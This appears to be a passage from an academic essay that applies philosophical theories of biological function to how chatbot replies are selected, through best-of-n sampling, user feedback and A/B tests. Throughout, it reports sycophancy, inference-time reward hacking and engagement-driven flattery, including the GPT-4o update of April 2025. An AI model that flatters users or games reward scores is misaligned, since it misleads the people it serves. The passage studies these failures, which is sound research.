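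An average over all replies can hide a large change in one kind of reply. Suppose that 5 per cent of the generator's draft comments gush, and that gushing comments always score highest. The woman gets a sober comment only if all n drafts are sober, which has a probability of 0.95^n. She therefore sees a gushing comment 18.5 per cent of the time with four drafts, 56 per cent with sixteen and 96 per cent with sixty-four, although the generator still gushes in only 5 per cent of its drafts.

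Real reward models are rarely so consistent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives a general formula. Best-of-n sampling changes how common a trait is by n times the covariance between having the trait and u^(n−1). In the example with four drafts, this is the rise of 13.5 percentage points, from 5% to 18.5%. But a covariance doesn't show that the trait caused the higher scores. Gushing comments would become just as common if they scored well only because they were long. In Sober's terms, the formula measures selection *of* a trait, whereas functions depend on selection *for* an effect.

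### Rivals without descendants

The four drafts vary and compete for a single place on the woman's screen, so they form a population under Garson's definition. The competition is especially clear in the soft version, because each draft's score is part of the sum that determines the others' chances.

The sorting also explains why this comment reached the screen rather than one of the other three. With sixteen drafts, it explains why 56 per cent of the comments users see are gushing when the generator writes only 5 per cent that way. It doesn't explain why the generator writes gushing comments at all, just as the admission rule in Sober's classroom doesn't explain how any of the children learned to read.

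Best-of-n sampling does not copy winning replies into later rounds. The software shows the user the winner and deletes the other drafts, but the generator's weights don't change, so 5 per cent of the next user's drafts will again be gushing. With a larger n, the software searches more of the replies that the generator could already write, but it still doesn't build on earlier winners.

Developers can change this by training a model on the winning outputs, as Beirami and colleagues report was done for Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The winning outputs then affect the weights through this training rather than through the sorting during deployment.

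On Millikan's theory, then, a winning comment gets no function of its own from the round. It might get one on Garson's theory, where survival without copying can be enough, because the winner did outlast its rivals. That function would be whatever effect made it outlast them.

### The choice comes before the reader

The woman's reaction cannot be the effect that led the software to choose the comment, because the software had scored the drafts and deleted the others before she read it. The software kept this comment because the reward model scored it higher than the rest. So on Garson's theory, the comment's function is to score well. Pleasing the woman is at most a welcome consequence, even if it is what the company hoped for.

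"To score well" is an informative answer to the question of what a comment is for, because scoring well is different from winning. A comment can score well and still lose to one that scores higher or, in the soft version, even to one that scores lower. By contrast, it would be empty to say that a zebra's stripes are for leaving more offspring, since that is just what it means for selection to favour them. "To score well" is more informative still when it describes what a feature of the comment is for. If the gushing raised the score and the correct spelling made no difference, then raising the score is a function of the gushing but not of the spelling.

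The result is still odd because it gives a comment addressed to a person a function that concerns only a program. The comment would have that function even if the woman closed the window without reading it. Anyone who thinks the flattery is there to please people will want to look further back, at how the reward model came to give flattery high scores.

### What the reward model learned from people

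Developers usually train reward models to score replies using people's choices between pairs of earlier replies. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer one reply to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first reply's lead in score. A lead of 1 point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88 per cent. The scores therefore summarize how earlier replies affected their readers. If gushing comments score well because earlier ones won people over, that effect on people helps explain what the woman sees.

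This history better supports attributing a function to the kind of comment than to the woman's particular comment. The earlier readers' reactions passed on a standard for comments, but her comment is not a copy of the ones they read. By Millikan's test, a change in an original should produce the same change in its copy. But if the earlier readers had seen different comments and shown the same tastes, the reward model would have learned much the same standard and picked the same draft for the woman. A less strict theory could still hold that gushing is common on users' screens partly because it pleased earlier readers, and that pleasing readers is therefore a function of gushing in general.

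Even so, the earlier readers were often paid raters rather than users, and winning over a rater is not quite the same effect as pleasing the person who asked. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might choose a reply that endorses a user's mistake because it seems kinder or because the rater shares the mistake. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies.

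Scores can also differ from what most people choose. According to Shapira and colleagues, under ideal conditions, agreement with the user gets the higher average score only if the average log-odds of people choosing it are positive. Suppose that 55 per cent of people choose the agreeing reply in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5 per cent do in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.20 in each of the nine and −2.94 in the tenth, for an average of −0.11. Agreement therefore gets the lower average score, even though most people choose it in nine of the ten comparisons.

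The same researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers ran best-of-n sampling, a larger n produced more agreement with users' mistakes on those questions and less on the others. Whether best-of-n sampling favours flattery therefore depends on the conversation.

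The experiment measured scores but did not trace them to particular raters, so only the theory links them to people's choices. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can also come from other parts of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages in the training of three families of open models, and training on preferences was not the main source in any of them. On one measure, preference training raised sycophancy in the model OLMo 3 by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by 8.0 points, and a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, raised it by 11.7.

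When a reward model picks a flattering answer, that is only weak evidence that it favours flattery, since all the drafts may have been flattering. A better test keeps the generator fixed and changes the reward model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) did this with the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers compared that reward model's choices with those of an idealised version, which they made by adding a request for truthful answers to each conversation before scoring.

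### A function from the device that made the reply

The comment might instead have a derived function, which a new item gets from the device that produced it. The reward model produces scores, not comments. If developers kept it because its scores matched people's choices, then each new score has the derived function of matching people's choices too. The generator produced the comment. If training gave the generator the function of satisfying users, then all four drafts had the derived function of satisfying this user, including the three that the software deleted, and selection gave the chosen draft no further function.

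The verdict changes if the device is the whole system, made up of the generator, the reward model and the rule that picks the winner. A company might keep such a system because its replies hold people's attention, which the trials in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) measured. The winning comment could then derive the function of holding the woman's attention from the company's earlier decision to keep the system, even though the system chose the comment before she read it. Best-of-n sampling would be part of how the system performs its function, much as the mechanism in a chameleon's skin hides the animal by producing a pattern.

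This is a better answer than the appeal to raters, because it does not require the comment to descend from anything. But a product has a derived function only if the device made it in roughly the way that worked in the past. A system that was kept because of how it chose among four drafts may work quite differently when it chooses among five hundred.

### When high scores and good replies come apart

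Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking ("inference" means running a trained model) as a failure in which stronger selection, such as a larger n, keeps raising the winners' scores and moving them further from the generator's usual output while their true quality falls. The hacking threshold is the point at which quality starts to fall.

They compare the failure to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value. If sixteen comments are equally good and the reward model's scores contain some error, the winner will be the comment with the largest error in its favour.

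Huang and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. As n grew, the selected answers' scores kept rising, but the proportion of correct answers rose and then fell. Khalaf and colleagues looked for the pattern in general conversation, using 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts from Pythia, a small language model. They used a reward model trained on human preferences as the measure of true quality, and trained much smaller reward models on its labels, a quarter of which were made wrong in some cases. In some runs the quality of the selected replies rose with n and then declined, and in others it declined from the start.

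A separate test used a single prompt, with scores made misleading for only the top 5 per cent of replies. When n was about 50 or more, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring reply.

The decline can be steep. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated replies with the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with a public reward model called OASST, raising n from 1 to 512. For comparison, they also ignored the reward model's score and chose whichever reply looked most typical of the generator's answers to school-level problems.

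| Test | Highest score wins: best accuracy at any n | Highest score wins: accuracy at n = 512 | Most typical reply wins: accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| Difficult reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% |

In one of their examples, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah, so the difference between Raymond and David is 100 pounds. One reply worked through the problem in numbered steps but halved David's amount instead of Sarah's, and arrived at 50. It still scored higher than almost all of the thousand candidates. Cases like this separate a high score from a correct answer, two properties that usually go together, just as a large green ball would separate color from size in Sober's toy. When the two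 differ, the replies selected are the ones with high scores.

A larger n makes this more likely because it moves the choice towards extreme scores. At n = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1 per cent of the generator's replies by score. The effect on quality depends on how common very large scoring errors are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that if such errors are rare enough, the highest scores still belong mostly to good replies, and more drafts keep helping. If they are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and the winner ends up no better than a random draft. If the errors are largest for bad replies, the winner can be worse than a random draft. They note that all this can happen "with not a single weight updated". Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, likewise conclude that strict selection suits scores with few extreme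 values, and that selection should be more cautious when extreme values are common.

Such failures may be less common in practice than the table suggests. Gui and colleagues had the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets and scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline at any n up to 256. The one clear decline, of about 6 percentage points, came when a reward model received the answer without the question.

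They also examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 replies to each prompt. The top-scoring replies were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing computer code. With one of those reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2, and with three others, any selection lowered accuracy, by as much as 17 percentage points. These results show that best-of-n sampling often works as intended, though they don't rule out a decline at a larger n.

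An experiment with a simulated robot arm is useful because its scores were explicitly forecasts. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short movements at a time. A second simulation predicted what each would do, and the arm carried out the one with the best forecast. When the researchers added errors to the forecasts, more candidates still helped slightly across 60 tasks. The share of runs that finished the task safely rose from 43.8 per cent at n = 1 to 47.0 per cent at n = 75, compared with 49.8 per cent at n = 75 when the forecasts were accurate. But more candidates made safe completion less likely on some tasks, which the researchers picked out because the problem was severe there. When the arm had to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50 per cent at n = 5 to 10 per cent at n = 75.

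A larger n also produced more movements that were safe in the forecast but unsafe in fact. In one analysis, such movements were chosen in 95 decisions at n = 5 and in 161 at n = 75. They won because of the forecast. They cannot have been selected for avoiding a collision, because they did not avoid one. Likewise, a comment that wins because the reward model predicts that people will like it is not selected for being liked, even when the prediction is right.

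Most of these experiments compare scores with correct answers or safe outcomes, not with readers' reactions. Long wrong answers may impress people too, so a fall in accuracy does not show that the selected replies please people less. Some replies, such as comments on a short story, also have no correct answer to compare with. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether there is any true numerical quality behind the scores when people have only compared replies in pairs.

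They judge a method by how often its replies would beat an ordinary reply in such a comparison. They prove that, under modest assumptions, best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is as good as any method on this measure, although too large an n can still lead to reward hacking. So with a modest number of drafts, a high score can be a good sign that the woman will like her comment, but the score still causes the choice, not her liking the comment.

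A reward model that predicted people's reactions perfectly could still favour false replies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 people on political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

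## Judging regeneration, ratings and other user feedback

Best-of-n sampling selects the woman's comment before she has read it, using a reward model's forecast of her reaction. After reading it, she can do some selecting herself by asking for another comment, rewriting the one she has, pressing a thumbs-up button or closing the window. Her actual reaction can cause this later selection. But an effect gives an item a function only if it helps explain why the item is there or how common it is, and some of these acts don't affect any reply.

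### What each act changes

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, has published figures on how often its users do these things. At the time, it served over 70 million replies a day, about eleven per conversation.

| What the user does | What changes at once | How often on Chai |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerates ("retries") a reply | A new reply takes its place | About 20% of replies |
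| Edits a reply | The user's wording takes its place | 3% of replies |
| Rates a reply | Nothing in the conversation | 1% of replies |
| Leaves | The conversation gets no more replies | Once per conversation |

Ratings are rare elsewhere too. According to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), only 1 to 3 per cent of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Continuing the conversation is also a kind of feedback, and a company can record it without asking users for anything.

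### Regenerating a reply

When the woman asks for another comment, the software sets aside the one she disliked and has the same frozen model write a new one. Whichever comment she keeps stays in the conversation.

The item here is a single comment, and there is one place for it to fill. It is less clear than it was with four drafts whether the two comments are rivals, because the user rejects the first before the second exists. On Dussault and Bouchard's reading of Garson, rivals must exist at the same time. The two comments do coexist if the app lets her go back to the first, but it would be odd for the second comment's function to depend on that feature.

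Regeneration also sorts more gently than best-of-n sampling. Suppose that users regenerate a share R of all the replies they see and a share a of the replies of some particular kind, and that they go on until they are satisfied. If the generator writes that kind of reply with frequency p, its frequency among the replies they keep is

p × (1 − a)/(1 − R).

With R at 20 per cent, as on Chai, regeneration can remove replies that users dislike but does little to make their favourites more common. A kind of reply that everyone rejects disappears from the replies users keep, but even one that nobody rejects becomes only 1.25 times as common. If 5 per cent of comments are gushing, at most 6.25 per cent of the comments users keep will be, whereas best-of-n sampling with four drafts could raise the figure to 18.5 per cent.

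Regeneration passes the check on effects, since the woman replaces the comment because she read it and disliked it. It is harder to say which effect counts, because people regenerate replies that are wrong or dull, or just to see what else they might get. Keeping a reply takes no effort, so she may have kept a comment only because it didn't annoy her.

On Garson's theory, a kept comment can have the function of pleasing its reader, or at least of not putting her off. Roloff defines such functions by replacing the ancestors in Millikan's theory with earlier stages of the same lasting thing. The comment is still on the woman's screen this evening because it pleased her this afternoon, though it may never please her again.

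The comment can also influence later replies, and here even Millikan's theory may allow a function. If the kept comment had been curt, the next reply would probably have been curter too, which is roughly her test for a copy. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe this kind of influence in Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. While trying to stop their models from overusing phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", they confirmed that the models tend to follow unwanted habits in the text they receive, which includes the conversation so far.

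A long conversation can therefore contain a small lineage of replies. Suppose the woman rejects two cool comments and keeps a warm one because it pleases her, and that later replies are warm because that one was. On Millikan's definition, the later replies come close to having the function of pleasing her, although nobody has changed the model's weights.

However, as Roloff explains the definition, a general explanation must link warmth to pleasing people, not just in one case, and three comments with one reader hardly establish that. Dozens of replies regenerated by one user over several weeks would be better evidence. Even then, the lineage ends with the conversation, and the next user starts from the same frozen weights. Garson describes an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one does. The father's response changes the infant, who then cries that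 way more often, whereas the woman's response changes her conversation but not the model's disposition to praise.

Edits are an odder case, because the next reply is then patterned on words that the model did not write. Chai Research treats an edit as a sign of serious frustration, since users usually resort to it after several failed retries. An edited reply is there because the user wanted those words, not because it was selected from several variants, so it has more in common with a tool that she made for herself.

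### Why a rating alone is only evidence

A thumbs-up does much less. The comment was on the screen before the woman pressed the button, and it stays there afterwards. Her pleasure only caused a rating to be stored in a database, which doesn't affect the next reply unless the software passes it to the model. Comments also don't compete for ratings, since she can approve every one of them, and nothing copies those she approves.

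A positive rating is like a tick that a reader pencils in a library book she enjoyed. The tick is evidence that she liked the book, but by itself it doesn't affect which books the library holds. If a librarian later counts the ticks and buys more books by the writers who have the most, readers' enjoyment will help to explain what is on the shelves.

If a company routinely trains its models on ratings, giving a thumbs-up seems to be part of a selection process, just as casting a ballot is part of an election even though it changes nothing until someone counts it. But the rating isn't selection by itself. Election rules also settle beforehand what a ballot counts towards, and users' reactions have no such rules. Nie and colleagues experimented with predictions of five reactions, including "love" emojis and written comments, but used only two to select training data: whether the user would continue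 within ten minutes, and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by contrast, trained a model to attract "love" emojis.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* investigates whether mouse and eye movements could help align language models with what users want. A record of how long a user's eyes lingered on a comment might be as useful to a developer as a thumbs-up, even though nobody would say that the user's eyes had selected the comment.

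Any one person's choices are also poor evidence. Nie and colleagues had three trained annotators judge the same pairs of replies. Training reward models on the annotations improved the models, but a single person's choices were too erratic to show it. Accuracy stayed at about 59 to 60 per cent when the models were tested against one annotator's choice, picked at random, but rose from about 67 to 71 per cent against choices on which all three agreed.

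Users' remarks in conversation can also be hard to use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large collections of chat logs for feedback that people gave in passing, such as requests for clarification. Training a model on what users had said, as well as on whether they were satisfied, improved its performance on short test questions written by people, but not on longer and more complex ones.

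### The Chai Research trials

In 2023, researchers working with Chai used records of user feedback to select a chatbot's replies. The generator in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. It had further training on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. Its weights stayed fixed during the trials. It generated four replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model chose one.

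The reward models learned from logs of Chai's own users. No annotator had marked the replies as good or bad, so the researchers took labels from what users did next:

- **The conversation continues.** A reply counts as good if the user goes on to send more messages. Requiring two further messages worked better than requiring one.
- **The user does not retry.** A reply counts as good if the user leaves it in place.
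- **Both.** A reply counts as good only if it meets both conditions.

The researchers trained a reward model on each of the three labels and compared all three models with a system that made no selection. Each system had its own group of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. The main measure was day-30 retention, the share of users still using the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

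| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

These changes are relative to the system without selection. If 10 per cent of its users were still there on day 30, a gain of 30.3 per cent would mean that about 13 per cent were still there with selection. Because users were assigned to groups at random, the differences are good evidence that selection brought people back. The error margins of the two largest gains overlap, so it isn't clear that the combined label did better than the retry label alone.

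The evidence is clearer that the retry label improved retention more than the continuation label did, although it barely lengthened conversations. A selector that is good at prolonging a conversation may be mediocre at bringing users back the next month, and vice versa.

Shorter tests measured only conversation length. Reward models improved steadily as the researchers gave them more logs, up to 24 million examples. Choosing among sixteen replies instead of four made conversations about 14 per cent longer, but it cost more and took more time. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent and a two-second delay by 6 per cent, so the researchers kept choosing among four.

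They also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5 per cent of replies. About 84 per cent of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2 per cent (±2.5), while one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8 per cent. The researchers concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than favouring the best-rated ones. Ratings did worse than the labels based on behaviour, but they are also much scarcer, and the reward models' performance depended heavily on the amount of data.

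The figures for conversation length leave out the most devoted users' longest sessions. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, but one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations would have skewed the average, so the researchers counted only those of up to 100 messages.

### Whether any training phase fixed the function

Another trial measured the effects of the selector and the generator separately. The researchers replaced Chai's version of GPT-J with Pygmalion, a version with different further training, and ran it with and without a reward model trained on the combined label. Compared with Chai's own generator and no selection, Pygmalion alone lengthened conversations by 16.4 per cent, the selector alone by 36.9 per cent, and the two together by 54.3 per cent. Using a formula that adds the two contributions, the researchers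 estimated that changing the generator contributed 16.7 per cent and adding the selector 37.2 per cent.

Three measurements are a weak test of such a formula, but the selector clearly worked nearly as well with either generator. Its effect on users therefore didn't depend on anything peculiar to how Chai had trained its own generator. That generator had learned to continue text, much of it fiction, and users' decisions to stay or leave had not shaped its weights. If its replies had the function of keeping people in conversation, that function came from something other than the generator's training.

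It came at least partly from training, because the reward model had been trained on what users did. Unlike paid raters, those users had come to the app for their own purposes and could leave whenever they liked. Certain kinds of reply had kept earlier users talking, so the reward model learned to score those kinds highly, and later users saw more of them. The effect a kind of reply had on users therefore influenced fairly directly how common it became.

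This route has a gap, though, because a reward model learns which replies *precede* further messages, whether or not they cause them, and a devoted user will keep talking after almost anything. Best-of-n sampling removes part of this problem, because all four drafts answer the same message from the same user, so the user's devotion doesn't favour one draft over another. But if devoted users' conversations happen to be full of pet names, the reward model may still favour pet names, even if they never kept anyone talking. The trials show that the selection as a whole affected users, but not which features of the replies were responsible.

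Retention, by contrast, was not one of the labels, and neither the generator nor the reward models trained on who came back after thirty days. The researchers used retention to compare the selectors, and found that the combined label gave the largest gain. Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric" and describes using best-of-n sampling in its live product. If the company kept this selector because it brought people back, the system's later replies can have the derived function of bringing people back.

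So the trials offer a candidate for a function that no training phase fixed, which is bringing people back rather than keeping them talking. The replies users read during the thirty days could not yet have had that function, because the comparison was still going on. The selection history behind it is also short, consisting of one comparison between three selectors and a system without one.

### What the selected replies were like

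The Chai trials measured users' behavior but not the content of the winning replies. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) examined the replies themselves in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using logs from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had put online. The logs held 3.1 million messages from users and as many from the bot.

The researchers trained small classifiers to predict how a user would react to a given reply. BlenderBot then wrote twenty candidate replies to each message, and a classifier chose the one most likely to get the desired reaction. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The researchers also used another language model, GPT-3.5, to answer simpler questions about what the replies were like. Its answers matched their own more than 90 per cent of the time.

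| Reaction the classifier predicted | Lead among crowdworkers | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| User writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 22.5% |

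The "lead" is the percentage of comparisons the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost. Selecting for any answer at all from the user produced more controversial and unfriendly replies, and crowdworkers liked them no better than ordinary ones. Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial replies. The researchers caution that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious conversations about injustice or a user's misfortunes.

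Each row covers only 200 replies. Selecting for any answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17 to 24.5 per cent and of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent, and the second difference could easily be chance. In a control, the researchers ignored users' reactions and chose whichever of the twenty candidates the generator gave the highest probability. Of these replies, 16 per cent were controversial, so choosing among twenty replies does not by itself produce controversy. It does seem to produce more questions. Ordinary replies asked for information 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent in the control and 47.5 per cent when the classifier predicted any answer.

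Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies may do well because they provoke people into answering again. On the selected-effects theory, drawing an answer could literally be the function of these replies, even though nobody at Meta wanted a quarrelsome bot. It would be their function if earlier provocative replies drew answers and the classifier scores provocative replies higher for that reason.

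The study makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. The researchers tested their selectors on old logs, so no user answered the replies the selectors chose. In a balanced test, the classifier was only 68 per cent accurate at telling replies that had drawn an answer from those that hadn't, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. No one varied the provocation while holding everything else constant.

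The study is stronger evidence that a record of feedback does not by itself determine which replies a later selector will favour. All the classifiers learned from the same logs of people talking to BlenderBot in 2022, but one way of interpreting those logs made controversial replies more common and another made them much rarer. The result depended on which of the users' reactions the researchers chose to count.

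### Later systems

Both studies used models that are now very old, but companies have continued to build selectors from users' behaviour. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it used a "router" to decide which of several models would handle each request (Fortune, 2025). According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the router continued to train on signals that included how often people preferred a response and when they switched models.

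The router chose a model before there was any reply to judge, so it did not sort replies. But users' reactions could make it send certain requests to certain models more often, and feedback would sustain that tendency. This meets the condition that a frozen chatbot's praise does not, because the reactions change the router, which makes the choice. If people who asked for comments on their stories kept switching to a warmer model, the router might learn to send such requests there. Warm comments would then become more common because people liked them, even if the models behind the router kept the same weights.

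The Decoder article *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI later removed the router for users on the free and $5 plans, but kept it for those on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI said feedback showed that users on the free and $5 plans preferred the standard chat.

Chai also moved towards choosing among models. According to the technology publication Latent Space, Chai's chief executive, William Beauchamp, has described this routing as a recommender system, the sort of software that suggests films or songs.

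Other developers use feedback to change the generator. In Meta's procedure, as Nie and colleagues describe it, a model writes several candidate replies to messages from recent traffic, and a reward model picks the best. This resembles best-of-n sampling, except that the winning replies are used to train the next version instead of being shown to users. The researchers repeated this for each new version, so winning replies could shape the model that wrote the next set of candidates and thus, in Millikan's terms, have descendants.

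The function of such a lineage depends on whose reactions guided the scores. Meta's researchers found users' behaviour too noisy to be the main guide, even after extensive filtering, and relied mostly on trained annotators. The function of the resulting style may therefore be to please annotators as much as to please users.

They also tried to prevent selection *for* length or emoji use by leaving out some pairs of replies that differed too much in either, so that the reward model would not learn to favour those features for their own sake. To detect selection *of* stylistic habits, they tracked which habits were more common among winning replies than among losing ones. The filtering did not always work. In the twelfth version, emoji use rose sharply and engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent, even though a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new replies higher than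 the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time.

Chai Research had planned from the start to use reinforcement learning to get the benefits of best-of-n sampling from a single draft. Its *AI Post Training* now reports continued improvement from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a base model with 1.6 trillion weights, and the company says its work optimises for user retention. If this training fully replaced the old selector, the model would write only one draft of each reply, and the selection that favoured that draft's style would have happened during training, before the conversation began.

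## Judging A/B tests of released versions

A company can base its decision to release a new version of its chatbot on how people behave when they use it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes randomised trials on live users as the standard for deciding whether a change to a product improves engagement. While best-of-n sampling and regeneration change which of a model's replies people see, such a trial can change which model they talk to, and so how often they meet a habit such as praise.

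### How the test works

Nie and colleagues describe the A/B tests that Meta runs on every update to its chat characters. The tests compare the updated model with the current one on two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user engages at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at least once. If people engage on 20 per cent of days with the current model and on 21 per cent with the updated one, breadth has risen by 5 per cent. Depth is harder to interpret because it leaves out everyone who never engages. If an update puts off the most casual users, depth can rise even if nobody uses the characters more.

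An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so the two groups should be alike in every other way, and a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. Biologists seldom have such clear evidence about selection in the wild.

A version includes the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the software places before each conversation) and often other settings. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports tests of a tool that suggests code while programmers type. Each test compared a candidate model and its editor settings with the model and settings then in use.

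The Copilot researchers also tracked "guardrail" measures, such as how many suggestions programmers accepted, dismissed or ignored, to check whether a candidate had met its goal by bad means, for instance by interrupting people more often. In one phase the goal was to replace two models with one while keeping the guardrail measures steady. If a fall in acceptance would have ruled out the winning candidate, then getting suggestions accepted is part of why programmers have it, even though it didn't win by getting more accepted than its rival. Selection can similarly keep eyes working without improving them.

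### A winner that multiplies

An A/B test chooses between whole versions of a model. Its result can explain why people have one version rather than the other, and therefore how common that version's habits are. If the old version gushes in 5 per cent of its comments on short stories and the new one in 20 per cent, replacing the old version with the new one for everybody makes gushing four times as common, although neither version's weights have changed.

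The versions are also clear rivals. They run at the same time, which satisfies even Dussault and Bouchard's reading of Garson, and they compete for users, since a person who talks to one by default is not talking to the other. The company fixes each version's share during the test, so neither gains at the other's expense until the decision. But only the versions in the test are rivals. The Copilot researchers drew a fresh sample of users for each experiment and did not directly compare their final model with the set of models they started from. Their results explain why each model replaced the one before it, but do not quite show that the last was better than the first.

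A/B tests differ from the other kinds of deployment-time selection mainly in copying. To serve the winning version to everyone, the company installs that version's weights on more computers, which makes copies even by Millikan's strict test.

The winner may also have descendants among later models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that whole trained models form a Darwinian population if they vary, new models inherit a good deal from old ones, and better performers leave more successors. Models can inherit through weights, a training recipe or a dataset. Each major update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT involved new post-training, so a personality that came from post-training might reach the next version only because the developer reused the recipe. The recipe would then play the role for that personality that genes play for hearts.

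Finally, in an A/B test, the replies affect people before the company selects a version. People read the replies and like them or come back the next day, and the company counts these responses to decide which version to release. Best-of-n sampling selects a reply using a reward model's forecast instead of the reply's actual effects, and an isolated thumbs-up changes nothing until somebody counts it.

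Millikan and Garson can therefore agree about A/B tests, which are closer to ordinary natural selection than anything else that happens to a chatbot after training. But this holds only if the winning version won because of what it did to users. Small differences in a test can be luck, and a version that wins by luck has not been selected for anything it does, just as a plain zebra that survives because lightning struck a striped one has not been selected for being plain.

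### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering GPT-4o went through such a test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees that engineers made many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. Evaluations of intelligence and safety cut these to a handful, which the company then tried on some of its users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

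OpenAI says that in these tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. It also has experienced staff talk to each candidate at length, in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of these staff thought HH felt slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had also seemed off to the team, because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate whatever the user said.

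The objectors had little evidence beyond their impressions. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not told its testers to look for it, and its launch checks did not measure it. The company therefore had to choose between good metrics and the misgivings of a few experts. OpenAI says it launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

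The release reached all users on a Friday. By Sunday the company had enough evidence to change the system prompt, which reduced the behaviour without changing the weights. It began withdrawing the release on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI released HH, against advice, because it had pleased the people who tried it. The company's explanation is unusually direct evidence about a selection process, since it comes from the people who made the choice. Companies can misdescribe their own reasons, but the employees who spoke to reporters gave a similar account.

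The claim that HH's *flattery* reached the public because users had liked it goes further, but it is plausible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI later analyzed HH and concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI hasn't described a test comparing HH with an otherwise identical version that didn't flatter users.

### What training did and what the test did

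HH became sycophantic while its weights were still changing, not because of the A/B test. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

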